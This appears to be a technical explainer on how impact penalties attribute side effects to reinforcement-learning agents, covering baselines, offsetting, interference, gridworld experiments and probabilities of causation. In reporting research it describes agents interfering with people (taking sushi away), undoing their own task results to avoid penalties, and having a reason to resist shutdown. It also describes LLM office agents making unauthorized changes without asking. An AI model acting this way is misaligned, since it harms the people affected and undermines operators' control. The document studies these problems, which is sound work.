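# Which side effects did an agent cause? Attribution when outcomes are random and several agents act

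## Side effects, impact penalties and the causal question behind them

In reinforcement learning, a designer assigns numerical rewards to outcomes, and a software agent or robot learns whatever behaviour collects the highest total. The rewards normally cover little beyond the task, so an agent can do its task well and still cause damage that the reward does not penalise. In AI safety, a side effect is a change to the environment that the agent's task did not call for. One proposed remedy is an impact measure, a rule that scores how much the agent changed the world and subtracts that score from its reward. Such a rule must distinguish the agent's own changes from those caused by chance, nature and other people, and that distinction is hard to state.

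Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, described the stock example of a side effect in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. An agent has to cross a room, and a vase stands on the direct path. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the agent could have gone around it.

In a slightly busier room, a robot has to push a cart from one door to the other. The vase stands on the straight line between the doors, and a detour takes a little longer. A person also uses the room and knocks the vase over in 10% of runs, a complication taken from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). On some days a second robot works there too. Which broken vases should count against the first robot?

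Some side effects are easy to attribute. The robot broke the vase if its cart ran into it while the person was elsewhere, but not if the robot went around the vase and the person knocked it over. Attribution is harder if the cart hit the vase a second before the person would have, if both robots hit it together, or if the robot parked its cart where the person had to squeeze past the vase.

A robot that loses reward whenever the vase breaks, even when a person breaks it, has a reason to keep the person out of the room. Researchers use the term "interference" for actions an agent takes to prevent changes it would not itself have caused. Krakovna and colleagues want the robot to leave the person alone in the 10% of runs that end in an accident, and still to avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%.

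### The form of an impact penalty

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, each a full description of the room at one moment, and a set of actions. Taking action a in state s gives a reward r(s, a). Transition probabilities p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) give the chance of each next state, and they depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, add a do-nothing action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

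This formalism does not represent the person or the second robot as separate agents. The transition probabilities include the effects of their actions, along with those of draughts and earthquakes, so in the first robot's model a vase broken by either of them is a chance event.

An impact penalty changes what the agent receives at each step to

r(s_t, a_t) − β·d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here s_{t+1} is the actual state and s′_{t+1} is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two, and β weights that distance relative to the task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, treat the baseline, the measure and the weight as three separate design choices.

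The 2018 paper uses the example of making an omelette to explain why an agent should be penalized for damage rather than forbidden to cause it. A ban on irreversible changes would stop the agent from breaking eggs even when someone wants an omelette. With a penalty, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the broken eggs, while the few seconds a robot saves by taking the straight line do not outweigh a broken vase.

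A simple choice for the measure d is the difficulty of getting from the present state back to the baseline state, but this gives the same maximum score to one smashed vase as to a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which calculates how much harder each possible state is to reach from the present state than from the baseline, and averages the losses. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, so breaking more vases raises the score.

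None of this settles who broke what. An example with invented numbers, which treats a whole run as a single step, shows where that question arises. Crossing the room gives a reward of 10 by the straight line and 9 by the detour, β is 3, and d is 1 if the vase is broken in only one of the two states and 0 otherwise. If nothing else breaks the vase, it is whole in the baseline. The straight line breaks it and so scores 10 − 3 = 7, while the detour scores 9, so the robot correctly takes the detour.

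Now suppose the person knocks the vase over while the robot is on its detour. If the baseline is the room as it was before the run, the robot scores 9 − 3 = 6 because of an accident it had no part in. If it had held the person back, it would have lost 1 for the delay and scored 8. If the baseline is instead a room in which the person had the same accident, the robot keeps its 9, and holding the person back would have scored only 8 − 3 = 5. Both calculations use the same measure, weight and broken vase, so the baseline alone decides whether the accident counts as the robot's doing.

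The baseline therefore determines which effects are attributed to the agent. The 2020 paper uses it to "filter out these outcomes that are not caused by the agent". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the field as penalizing departures from a baseline, often a scenario in which the agent takes no action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) improves the other two parts. It allows arbitrary scoring functions in the measure d and replaces the fixed weight β with one that adjusts during operation, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations. But if a penalty counts the person's accidents against the robot, these changes would calibrate the penalty better without correcting that error.

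### General and actual causation

"Carts break vases" is a claim about general causation, a tendency that holds across many cases, while "this cart broke this vase" is about actual causation (also "token" or "singular" causation), in which one particular event brings about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) illustrates the distinction with "drowsy driving causes crashes" and "the drought caused the famine". A thousand simulated runs can establish that carts break vases without establishing whether the cart or the person broke a particular vase.

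The theory of general causation is much more settled than that of actual causation. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reports that every existing mathematical framework defines general causation precisely, but that a universal definition of actual causation has been hard to find, and some authors have given up on a single definition and use several instead.

It also matters when the question is asked. A robot choosing a path needs to know what each path would do to the vase, while the owner of a broken vase wants to know whose fault it was. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, calls the first problem "effects of causes" and the second "causes of effects". The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the same mathematics for both. Dawid thinks this is a mistake, because attribution seems to require some form of counterfactual reasoning and prediction does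 not. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, make a similar distinction for impact measures, saying that comparing a past event with a world where it did not happen requires counterfactual reasoning, while comparing future events requires causal reasoning.

General causation is usually associated with prediction and actual causation with attribution. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) argues that this contrast mixes two distinctions, one between general and singular causation and the other between prospective and retrospective questions. This seems right for robots, because "Will this cart, on this run, break this vase?" is a prospective question about a single event.

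*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) shows how much a definition of side effects can do with prediction alone. Under its definition, which is meant for pricing the risks of AI agents, an action has side effects if, compared with a null action, it changes the probabilities for some designated part of the outside world, such as a ledger or a production system, and the agent cannot reverse the change by itself, freely and at once. The contract fixes the null action in advance so that an operator cannot pick the comparison that makes its own conduct look cheapest.

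In the room example, the straight line easily meets the definition, since it is certain to break the vase, while standing still leaves the risk at 10%. But suppose the robot takes the detour and its weight shakes the floor, raising the risk from 10% to 12%. The detour then meets the definition too. If the vase breaks, we can't tell from the definition whether the shaking broke it.

An impact penalty has to serve for both attribution and prediction. The formula scores the state that actually occurred, which amounts to an attribution after each step. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected score, which requires prediction. A flaw in the attribution rule will therefore misplace blame after the event and also affect how the agent plans.

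### A structural model of the vase

Structural causal models give these questions a notation. Such a model is a set of equations that fixes each variable from its direct causes and from background variables. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, call the background variables exogenous, since factors outside the model determine them, and the rest endogenous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses two children, a window and some rocks as its example, and the vase fits the same shape. Three endogenous variables are enough:

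- C = 1 if the cart runs into the vase's stand, and 0 if the robot detours or stays put.
- K = 1 if the person knocks into the stand, and 0 if not.
- V = 1 if the vase ends up broken, and 0 if it stays whole.

With background variables U_C and U_K, the equations are C = U_C, K = U_K and V = max(C, K), so either collision is enough to break the vase.

A context u is one setting of all the background variables, here a pair (u_C, u_K). The context determines every other value, so chance enters only through the draw of the context, which in a simulator is the random seed. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models repeated decisions this way. The true equations stay the same, and a new context is drawn each period from a fixed probability distribution. In the vase room, u_K = 1 has probability 0.1.

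An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by overriding its equation, and leaves the other equations alone. If M is the model, M_{C←0} is M with the equation C = U_C replaced by C = 0. Intervening differs from selecting the runs in which C happened to be 0. Suppose the person comes in on half of all runs, and the robot detours only when it sees them. The person breaks the vase in 20% of the runs with a detour, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that detours make breakage more likely. When C is set to 0 on every run, the person still comes in on only half of them, so the vase breaks in 10% of runs.

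The but-for test now takes one line. Lawyers have long used it, and the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same thought in 1973, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) recounts: a cause makes a difference to what would have happened without it. In the notation of Halpern and Pass, where ⊨ means "holds in", the cart's collision is a but-for cause of the breakage in model M and context u if

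(M, u) ⊨ C = 1 and V = 1, and (M, u) ⊨ [C ← 0] V = 0.

In words, the cart hit the stand, the vase broke, and with the same background draws and no cart the vase would have stayed whole. The test for the person replaces C with K. The small model has four contexts:

| Context (u_C, u_K) | Vase | Vase if C ← 0 | Vase if K ← 0 | But-for cause of the breakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | whole | whole | whole | no breakage |
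| (1, 0) | broken | whole | broken | the cart |
| (0, 1) | broken | broken | whole | the person |
| (1, 1) | broken | broken | broken | neither |

The equations are the same in every row, so nobody can determine the actual cause from them without the context. For example, V depends on K in the model even on a morning when the person never came near the vase.

The but-for test is also closely related to the impact penalty. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna treats any difference from a world in which the agent does nothing as something the agent caused. When nothing is random, this is the same as applying the but-for test to the whole state of the room at once.

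Three difficulties must be resolved before the test can yield a usable impact measure. The first is that outcomes are random. The same action in the same state can leave the vase whole or broken, and it is unclear which random draws to use when imagining the run without the action. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) encounter the same problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, where randomness makes it hard to tell what an agent's actions did. Krakovna called the random case an open question for side effects.

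Another process might have produced the same effect without the robot, either because it would have started if the robot had not acted or because it was already sufficient by itself. In the last row of the table, for example, the vase breaks but the test identifies no cause.

Other agents may change their actions in response to the robot's. Halpern and colleagues describe a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. In the vase room, the person may step out of the cart's way and into the vase. The equation K = U_K cannot represent this possibility.

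## Comparing the agent with inaction

Suppose nothing in the room is random. The person comes in at the same step of every run and follows the same path, so the current state and the robot's action determine the next state. The question "What would have happened without the robot?" then has one answer, provided we know which of the robot's actions to remove. Researchers have tried removing all of them and removing only the latest one. The oldest approach removes none and compares the room before and after. Each choice gives a different definition of what the agent caused.

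### Three baselines

I(s) is the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step. In a room where only the robot moves, I(s) = s, because nothing changes while the robot stands still.

The starting-state baseline is s′_t = s_0, the room as it was when the run began, so every change since then counts as the agent's effect. This works if the robot is the only thing that moves, but it leads to interference once a person is in the room, as the earlier example showed.

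The inaction baseline is s′_t = I^t(s_0), the state the room would have reached after t steps if the agent had done nothing from the start. A vase that the person breaks is broken in both runs, so it does not count as a difference between them, as in the but-for test.

"Doing nothing" can mean more than one thing. Armstrong and Levinstein, who proposed the comparison in 2017, had in mind a world where nobody deployed the agent. Later work usually assumes an agent that is present but always takes the do-nothing action. Lindner and colleagues note that the two can differ, because an agent may affect its surroundings just by being there. If the person swerves around an idle robot and hits the vase, the vase also breaks in the do-nothing run, so the robot loses no reward. The breakage would count if the comparison were with a room that has no robot.

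Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, s′_t = I(s_{t−1}). It starts from the agent's actual state one step ago and replaces only the agent's last action with doing nothing. It therefore attributes effects to single actions, and whatever the agent did earlier is part of the background.

In this simple form, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent putting a vase on a conveyor belt. Right after the action the vase is still whole, so there is no damage to penalize. When the vase falls off the end a few steps later, there is still no penalty, because it would have fallen even if the agent had done nothing on the last step.

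The usual repair is an inaction rollout, a simulation of the future in which the agent does nothing more. One rollout starts from the actual state s_t and another from the baseline state I(s_{t−1}), and the penalty compares the two futures. If V_x(s) is the value of state s by some yardstick x, such as how easily the agent can reach a particular state, then the value of the whole rollout is

RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ_{k≥0} γ^k · V_x(I^k(s)),

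where γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. In the belt example the vase breaks in the rollout from s_t and survives in the rollout from I(s_{t−1}), so the agent pays when it puts the vase down. Turner and colleagues compared the rollouts at a single later moment, which is easier to compute but misses any effect that comes after it.

### Offsetting

The stepwise baseline is meant to prevent offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own work to get back to the baseline. Inaction from the start also excludes the person's accidents, but it doesn't prevent offsetting.

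Suppose a vase is already on a moving belt and the robot's task is to rescue it. The run lasts 20 steps, and the robot earns a one-time reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. The vase is broken from step 5 onwards if nobody touches it, and from step 8 onwards if the robot rescues it and then puts it back. β is 3 and d works as in the earlier example, except that for the stepwise baseline d is 1 when the vase ends up broken in one of the two rollouts but not the other. The numbers are invented, but the set-up follows a test environment by Krakovna and colleagues.

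| Baseline | Rescue the vase and stop | Rescue it, then put it back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 − 0 = 50 | 50 − 39 = 11 |
| Inaction from the start | 50 − 48 = 2 | 50 − 9 = 41 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 50 − 3 = 47 | 50 − 6 = 44 |

When the baseline is inaction from the start, the robot receives a penalty of 3 on each of the 16 steps where its vase is whole and the baseline vase is broken. It scores much higher if it collects the reward and then lets the vase break. The penalty correctly attributes the vase's survival to the robot, but it counts that survival like any other change, even though saving the vase was the point of the task. The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue only once, when it happens, so the robot gains nothing by letting the vase break afterwards.

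### The gridworld experiments

In a 2019 revision of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. The agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every state and updates it from experience. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, with no random exploration in the last 1,000, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

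The Sushi environment tests for interference. A belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, agents penalized by relative reachability scored 0 because they took the sushi away. Agents penalized by attainable utility, a similar measure based on how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, did the same. With either inaction baseline, penalized agents scored close to 1. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

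One penalty passed with the starting-state baseline only because it had no influence on what the agent did. It measured only whether the agent could get back to the starting state, which is impossible once the belt has moved on, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

The Vase environment, with the belt and the rescue described above, tests for offsetting. Agents did well with the starting-state baseline, and with the stepwise baseline under every measure. With inaction from the start as the baseline, the result depended on the measure. Agents scored 0 with discounted relative reachability, which counts a state as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there. After a rescue, states with a broken vase are more steps away than they are in the baseline run, and the measure counts that as a loss. The undiscounted version measures only whether a state can be reached at all. If it also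 ignores gains, taking the vase off the belt incurs no penalty, because the agent can always put it back, so the agent has nothing to offset.

These results are better evidence about incentives than about practical performance. The researchers picked the best weight β for each penalty from eight values between 0.1 and 300, judging by a score the agent never saw, so a badly chosen weight probably doesn't explain the failures. But they designed each world to expose one particular fault, and they gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, which a robot in a real room would have to learn.

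### When an agent has a reason to interfere

The 2019 revision described interference only informally, but in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues defined it exactly. Their method rewards the agent for staying able to do tasks that someone might set later, which has much the same effect as penalizing it for losing that ability. Each possible future task i is to reach some goal state, and F(i) is the probability that this task comes up. If the goal is N_i(s) steps away from state s, the task is worth γ^{N_i(s)}, which is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there.

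To check for interference, take away the reward for the present task and leave only this auxiliary reward. Let W_π(s_0) be the discounted total that a policy π then collects from the starting state, and let π′ be the baseline policy, such as always doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if some policy π_int satisfies

W_{π_int}(s_0) > W_{π′}(s_0).

In other words, the agent would find it worthwhile to act even if it had no task.

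The paper's smallest example has two states and fits the vase room well. Let x_0 be the room with the vase whole and x_1 the room with it broken for good. The room starts in x_0 and moves to x_1 when the person breaks the vase, unless the robot holds the person back. With the plain future-task reward, holding the person back scores higher whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)·F(1). At γ = 0.99, the robot will interfere unless a future task that needs the broken vase is at least a hundred times as likely as one that needs it whole.

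The remedy adds an imaginary reference agent that follows π′ from the start. After T steps, the real agent is in state s_T and the reference agent is in s′_T. Both then head for the goal of the future task, and the real agent gets its reward only once both have arrived. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the task is worth γ^{max(n, n′)}.

Proposition 2 of the paper states that this change removes the interference incentive in a deterministic environment, meaning that W_π(s_0) ≤ W_{π′}(s_0) for every policy π. Since max(n, n′) is at least n′ and γ is below 1, no policy can get more than γ^{n′} from any task at any time. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so n = n′ and it gets exactly γ^{n′}. Summing over all tasks and time steps preserves the inequality.

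In the vase room, if the vase breaks in the baseline run, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs the vase intact. Such a task is worth 0 whatever the robot does, so the robot gains nothing by stopping the person from breaking the vase.

The proposition shows only that an agent with no task can do no better than follow the baseline policy; other policies may do equally well. It also does not prevent offsetting, since the reference agent runs from the start of the episode. The proof requires a single baseline state at each moment, which a random environment does not have.

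The experimental results were consistent with the proof. In Sushi, an agent that computed the future-task reward exactly interfered once per episode without the baseline and never with it. A version that estimated the reward with a small neural network interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. Interfering required a longer route in this version of Sushi, so the agents without a baseline gave up time to take the sushi away. In the paper's other gridworlds, the network version caused as many side effects with the baseline as without it, so avoiding interference did not appear to make the agent more careless.

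### The open door

The 2020 paper also argued against the stepwise baseline. In its Door example, an agent must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase in the house. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

The robot in the vase room could face the same choice after opening a door to bring in its cart. Suppose the penalty again uses the stepwise baseline with rollouts and a β of 3. When the robot opens the door, the rollout from the new state predicts a broken vase and the rollout from the old state does not, so the robot receives a penalty of 3. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the robot can move on and leave the door open without further penalty. Closing the door does not cancel the first penalty, and if the measure counts changes in either direction, it adds another 3 because the robot has again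 changed what will happen to the vase. If the robot is in any hurry, it will therefore leave the door open.

If the baseline is inaction from the start, the outcome is compared with a room where the door never opened. The robot receives a penalty if the vase breaks and no penalty for the vase if it closes the door in time, so it has a reason to close the door.

The stepwise baseline did identify the right cause, since opening the door put the vase in danger. But under this baseline an omission can never count as an effect of the agent, because the comparison would be between doing nothing and doing nothing. Suppose an agent driving a car accelerates towards a crossing and will then roll on at a steady speed unless it brakes. It is penalized for the predicted collision with a pedestrian when it accelerates. After that, the baseline is to keep rolling and hit the pedestrian, so braking counts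 as the deviation.

Rollouts can also count harm that the agent would go on to prevent. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent jumps, the rollout allows it no further actions, so it can't prepare for the landing. The first step of a safe plan can then look like an accident. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead. This would help with the door, at least if the measure counts only losses. A robot whose policy is to close the door would get no penalty for opening it, and a robot whose policy is to leave it open would get a penalty of 3.

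Naiff and Goel discuss a related option, in which the agent chooses a whole plan for the next τ steps and compares it with τ steps of inaction. They observe that this is the same as restarting the inaction baseline now. It would give the robot a reason to close the door, but within those τ steps it would also give a robot a reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

### When doing nothing means a crash

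All the inaction baselines depend on doing nothing being a sensible comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give a counterexample, an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent does nothing at any point, the car leaves the road and crashes. Suppose the agent takes a bend too fast and spills a passenger's coffee. The coffee would also have spilled in the crash, so no side effect is counted under the stepwise baseline. Almost any damage the agent does to the car or its contents will go uncounted for the same reason.

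Starting the comparison earlier helps only if the car was parked at the time. Lindner and colleagues mention an agent that takes over from a human driver, so the car is already moving in the starting state. A policy that follows the road would be a better baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this, but add that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the particular task.

Lindner and colleagues say a baseline should represent a safe policy. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent did not cause it. For attribution, I think the second view must be right in principle, since comparing the agent with an ideal driver would count every shortfall from the ideal as damage. But that view depends heavily on what "by default" means. In the winding road example, nobody would call a car with no one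 steering the normal course of events.

### The trade-off between delayed effects and offsetting

A robot that puts a rescued vase back on the belt and a robot that closes a door are both undoing something they did earlier, but only the second should. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo in both cases, and the baseline of inaction from the start creates it in both. The starting-state baseline handles both cases correctly but leads to interference.

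According to the 2020 paper, the difference comes from the task. The robot took the vase off the belt to save it, so it should not undo that result. It opened the door only to get out, so it should undo any unwanted effects of opening it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the robot with inaction from the start and using a task reward that protects the task's results. Instead of a single reward for the rescue, the robot would receive a reward on every step that the vase is whole. In the example above, a reward of 4 per step would outweigh the penalty of 3, so the robot would leave the vase where it was safe.

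Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage in the states it is rewarded for maintaining. Many tasks have no finished state to reward, because the agent earns its reward gradually. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing the task has a reason to resist being switched off. They call offsetting an unsolved problem and ask for a new baseline.

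Their own suggestion is to draw a causal graph of the agent and its environment, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent would have to leave the effects of reaching the goal in place but could undo any others. So far this works only for tasks with a distinct goal state. It also changes the role of the baseline, which was supposed to show what the agent caused, because the designer now needs a causal model before the penalty can treat the agent's effects correctly.

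### Comparing the agent with what people expected

A rival proposal compares the agent's behaviour with what people expected it to do, rather than with inaction. In traffic, for example, the stepwise baseline implies that every driver has an enormous impact on everyone else by staying awake, since the alternative is a pile-up. If the comparison is with drivers who never left home, each driver has an impact by taking up space on a road that would have been empty. Comparing behaviour with expectations implies that ordinary driving has almost no impact and that falling asleep at the wheel has a great deal, as most people would say.

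The proposal also gives sensible answers in simple cases in the vase room. Breaking the vase counts because nobody expects the robot to drive into it. Leaving a door open also counts, although it is an omission, because people expect the robot to close the door behind it.

It is hard to find out what people expected, because different people may expect different things and one person may have no definite expectation. The comparison is still a counterfactual, because someone has to work out how the run would have gone if the robot had behaved as expected. A robot known for breaking vases could also break another one without any penalty, because people would expect it to. The proposal is more convincing as an account of what people find impactful than as a rule for training, and its supporters have mostly offered it as an account. Whether a baseline should follow expectations or moral norms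 is a separate question.

Another alternative to inaction, which Kosoy suggested in 2021, is to compare the agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* discusses this idea as a standard for how well an agent performs, not as a way to measure impact. But the comparison would suit the winding road, where a human driver would keep the car on the road.

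### Where the baselines stand

Recent work has used these baselines more than it has tested them. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) chose the stepwise inaction baseline for a gridworld with large breakable vats, some of which have a person trapped inside. They argued that this baseline avoids penalizing the same action several times and does not penalize inaction. In the simplest world, 3.8% of the vats stayed intact when the agent had only its task reward, and 99.5% stayed intact when the penalty was added.

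That shows the penalty works, but the experiment did not compare this baseline with the others. The other person in these worlds never moves, so the agent had nobody to interfere with. The results also show a drawback of not penalizing inaction. In a world where a vat with a person inside stood in the way, the task-only agent smashed the vat as a shortcut, freeing the person 98.7% of the time. With the penalty, the rate fell to 0.3%. It rose to 99.8% only after Tong and colleagues added a separate reward for helping others.

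Other researchers let the designer choose the comparison. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty from each outcome for harm relative to a reference action. The reference action can be fixed in advance or taken from a baseline policy. In medicine, the designer can therefore compare surgery with a less invasive treatment rather than with doing nothing, which might be the worst option.

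Recent papers still use the old test worlds, but often without a baseline. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) uses the vase on the conveyor belt and has the designer write out the conditions to monitor, such as whether the vase is broken or off the belt. It treats putting the vase back as wrong behaviour. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a world where taking the shortest route permanently pushes a box into a corner. That route earns a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while the safe detour gets 43 on both. In both papers, a person decided beforehand what counts as a side effect, so neither tests a general method of attribution.

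*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) takes a simpler approach for software agents built on language models. It tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, it listed the changes the user had authorized and counted any other change the agent made as collateral damage. Agents caused collateral damage in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. When a request was ambiguous, the agent was supposed to ask before changing anything, but in 38.8% of those runs it made changes without asking.

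No inaction baseline is necessary here, because the log records every change the agent made. A colleague's edits can't count against the agent, so it gains nothing by preventing them. But the log omits the consequences of the agent's changes. If an authorized email causes a colleague to cancel the wrong meeting, the benchmark records no collateral damage. In the vase room, the same method would record that the robot opened the door, but not that the wind knocked over the vase.

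## Random outcomes: the same luck or the average

The comparisons with inaction so far assumed that nothing in the room is random. In the vase room, the person has an accident in 10% of runs, so there is more than one possible outcome if the robot does nothing. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a penalty should compare the robot's run with one specific alternative, in which the person either was or was not going to have the accident, rather than with an average over everything the person might have done.

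### Three ways to compare

Suppose the baseline is inaction from the start, and the impact is one unit whenever the vase ends up broken in either the actual run or the baseline run, but not both. The simplest way to get a baseline run is to simulate it separately, with fresh random draws. The algorithm in the 2020 paper does this by sampling the next states of the real agent and the reference agent independently.

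With independent draws, even a robot that never moves appears to have an impact. The person breaks the vase only in the actual run in 9% of cases (0.1 × 0.9), and only in the baseline run in another 9%, so the two runs differ in 18% of cases.

This matters because the amount added to the penalty depends on the policy. If the real vase breaks in a fraction p of runs, the two runs differ in a fraction 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. This fraction is lowest when p is 0. With independent draws, the robot can therefore cut its expected impact from 18% to 10% by preventing all the person's accidents, which is the interference that the baseline was meant to remove.

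Comparing averages removes the noise. If the vase breaks in 10% of actual runs and 10% of baseline runs, the impact is zero. But suppose the person would break the vase in 10% of runs, and a robot saves it in all of those but breaks it in one ninth of the others. The vase still breaks in 0.9 × 1/9 = 10% of runs, so the robot also scores zero, because its rescues in some runs offset the breakages it causes in others.

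The remaining option is to run the baseline in the same context, with the same random draws. The idle robot then scores zero, because the person has the same accidents in both runs. The robot that trades one vase for another scores 20%, half from rescues and half from breakages.

| What the robot does | Vase breaks | Independent draws | Difference of averages | Same context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
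| Stands still | 10% | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| Prevents every accident | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Prevents every accident, breaks as many vases itself | 10% | 18% | 0 | 20% |
| Always drives into the vase | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Only the same-context comparison distinguishes the idle robot from the robot that trades vases. It amounts to applying the but-for test to each context separately.

### Interference with the seed held fixed

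Krakovna and colleagues therefore refine their definition so that an interference incentive exists if, for some random seed u, some policy π collects more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy π′, i.e. W_π(s_0; u) > W_{π′}(s_0; u). Fixing the seed makes the environment deterministic, so the earlier proof that the baseline policy does at least as well as any other applies to each seed separately, provided the reference agent runs on the same seed.

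A future task that needs the vase whole gives a reward of 1 only if both the robot's vase and the reference agent's survive. Ignoring discounting, if the two outcomes are drawn independently, an idle robot's expected reward is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and holding the person back raises it to 0.9. If the outcomes share a random seed, both vases survive or break together when the robot is idle, so its expected reward is already 0.9 and it gains nothing by interfering.

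In a simulator, a programmer can start two copies of the room from the same seed, but this alone doesn't guarantee the same luck in both. A random number generator produces numbers in order, so if the robot's move uses one extra number, the simulator uses a different number for the person, who may no longer have the accident. To prevent this, each source of chance needs its own stream of numbers.

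A real room has no random seed to copy. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could implement their refined definition outside simulated environments. Learning the transition probabilities very accurately would not solve this, because they don't determine what would have happened with the same luck.

### What the probabilities leave open

Suppose the robot can take a shortcut close to the vase's stand. It never touches the stand, but the floor shakes, and the vase then breaks in 30% of runs instead of 10%. An operator measured both rates by assigning the path at random over many thousands of runs. On one run, the robot takes the shortcut and the vase breaks. Did the robot cause the vase to break?

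Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the quantity this question calls for, the probability of necessity. If A = 1 means that the robot takes the short cut and V = 1 that the vase breaks, it is

PN = P(V_{A←0} = 0 | A = 1, V = 1),

the probability that the vase would have stayed whole without the short cut, given that the robot took it and the vase broke.

The two frequencies determine only a range for PN. Let x be the share of runs in which the vase breaks whichever path the robot takes. Then the vase breaks only with the short cut in 0.3 − x of runs, only without it in 0.1 − x, and on neither path in 0.6 + x. No share can be negative, so x lies between 0 and 0.1. Since PN = (0.3 − x)/0.3, it lies between 2/3 and 1.

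Tian and Pearl prove the general result. With P₁ for the risk under the action and P₀ for the risk without it,

max(0, P₁ − P₀)/P₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(P₁, 1 − P₀)/P₁.

The bounds require the choice of action to be unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. Random assignment guarantees this. The bounds are also sharp, meaning that for every value in the range, some model that fits the data produces it. Three such models for the vase are easy to describe.

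In the threshold model, each vase stands at a random distance from the edge, and a stronger jolt topples every vase that a weaker one would, plus some others. In the separate-draws model, each path has its own random draw, independent of the other. In the sliding model, the shaking moves every vase a little to the right, so those that would have fallen off the left side stay on and others fall off the right.

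| | Threshold | Separate draws | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks on either path | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Breaks only with the short cut | 20% | 27% | 30% |
| Breaks only without it | 0% | 7% | 10% |
| Survives on either path | 70% | 63% | 60% |
| Probability of necessity | 2/3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Runs in which the path makes a difference | 20% | 34% | 40% |

All three models give a 10% risk without the short cut and a 30% risk with it. More runs would make these estimates more precise but would not help to choose between the models, because each run shows what happens on only one path.

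The range is narrow enough for some purposes. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when an exposure more than doubled the risk. When an action raises the risk, their lower bound on PN is 1 − P₀/P₁, so more than doubling the risk guarantees that PN is above one half. The short cut triples the risk, so under every model it more likely than not caused the harm. If it had raised the risk only from 10% to 15%, PN could be anything from 1/3 to 1.

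The gap matters more for an impact penalty. In this example, the rewards are still 10 for the short cut and 9 for the detour, β = 3, and the detour leaves the vase exactly as inaction would. A same-context penalty applies to every run in which the path makes a difference. The short cut is then worth 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 in the threshold model, 10 − 1.02 = 8.98 with separate draws, and 10 − 1.2 = 8.8 in the sliding model. The robot therefore takes the short cut in the threshold model and the detour in the other two, although the same number of vases break in all three.

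### Narrowing the range

The range sometimes shrinks to a single value. A cart that drives straight into the stand is certain to break the vase, so P₁ = 1 and both bounds equal 0.9. This is why the problem did not arise in the small model with two collisions at the start of the report. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, show that when the two frequencies are the only evidence, the bounds can be equal only if one of the actions has a certain outcome, a condition they call "a most unusual state of affairs".

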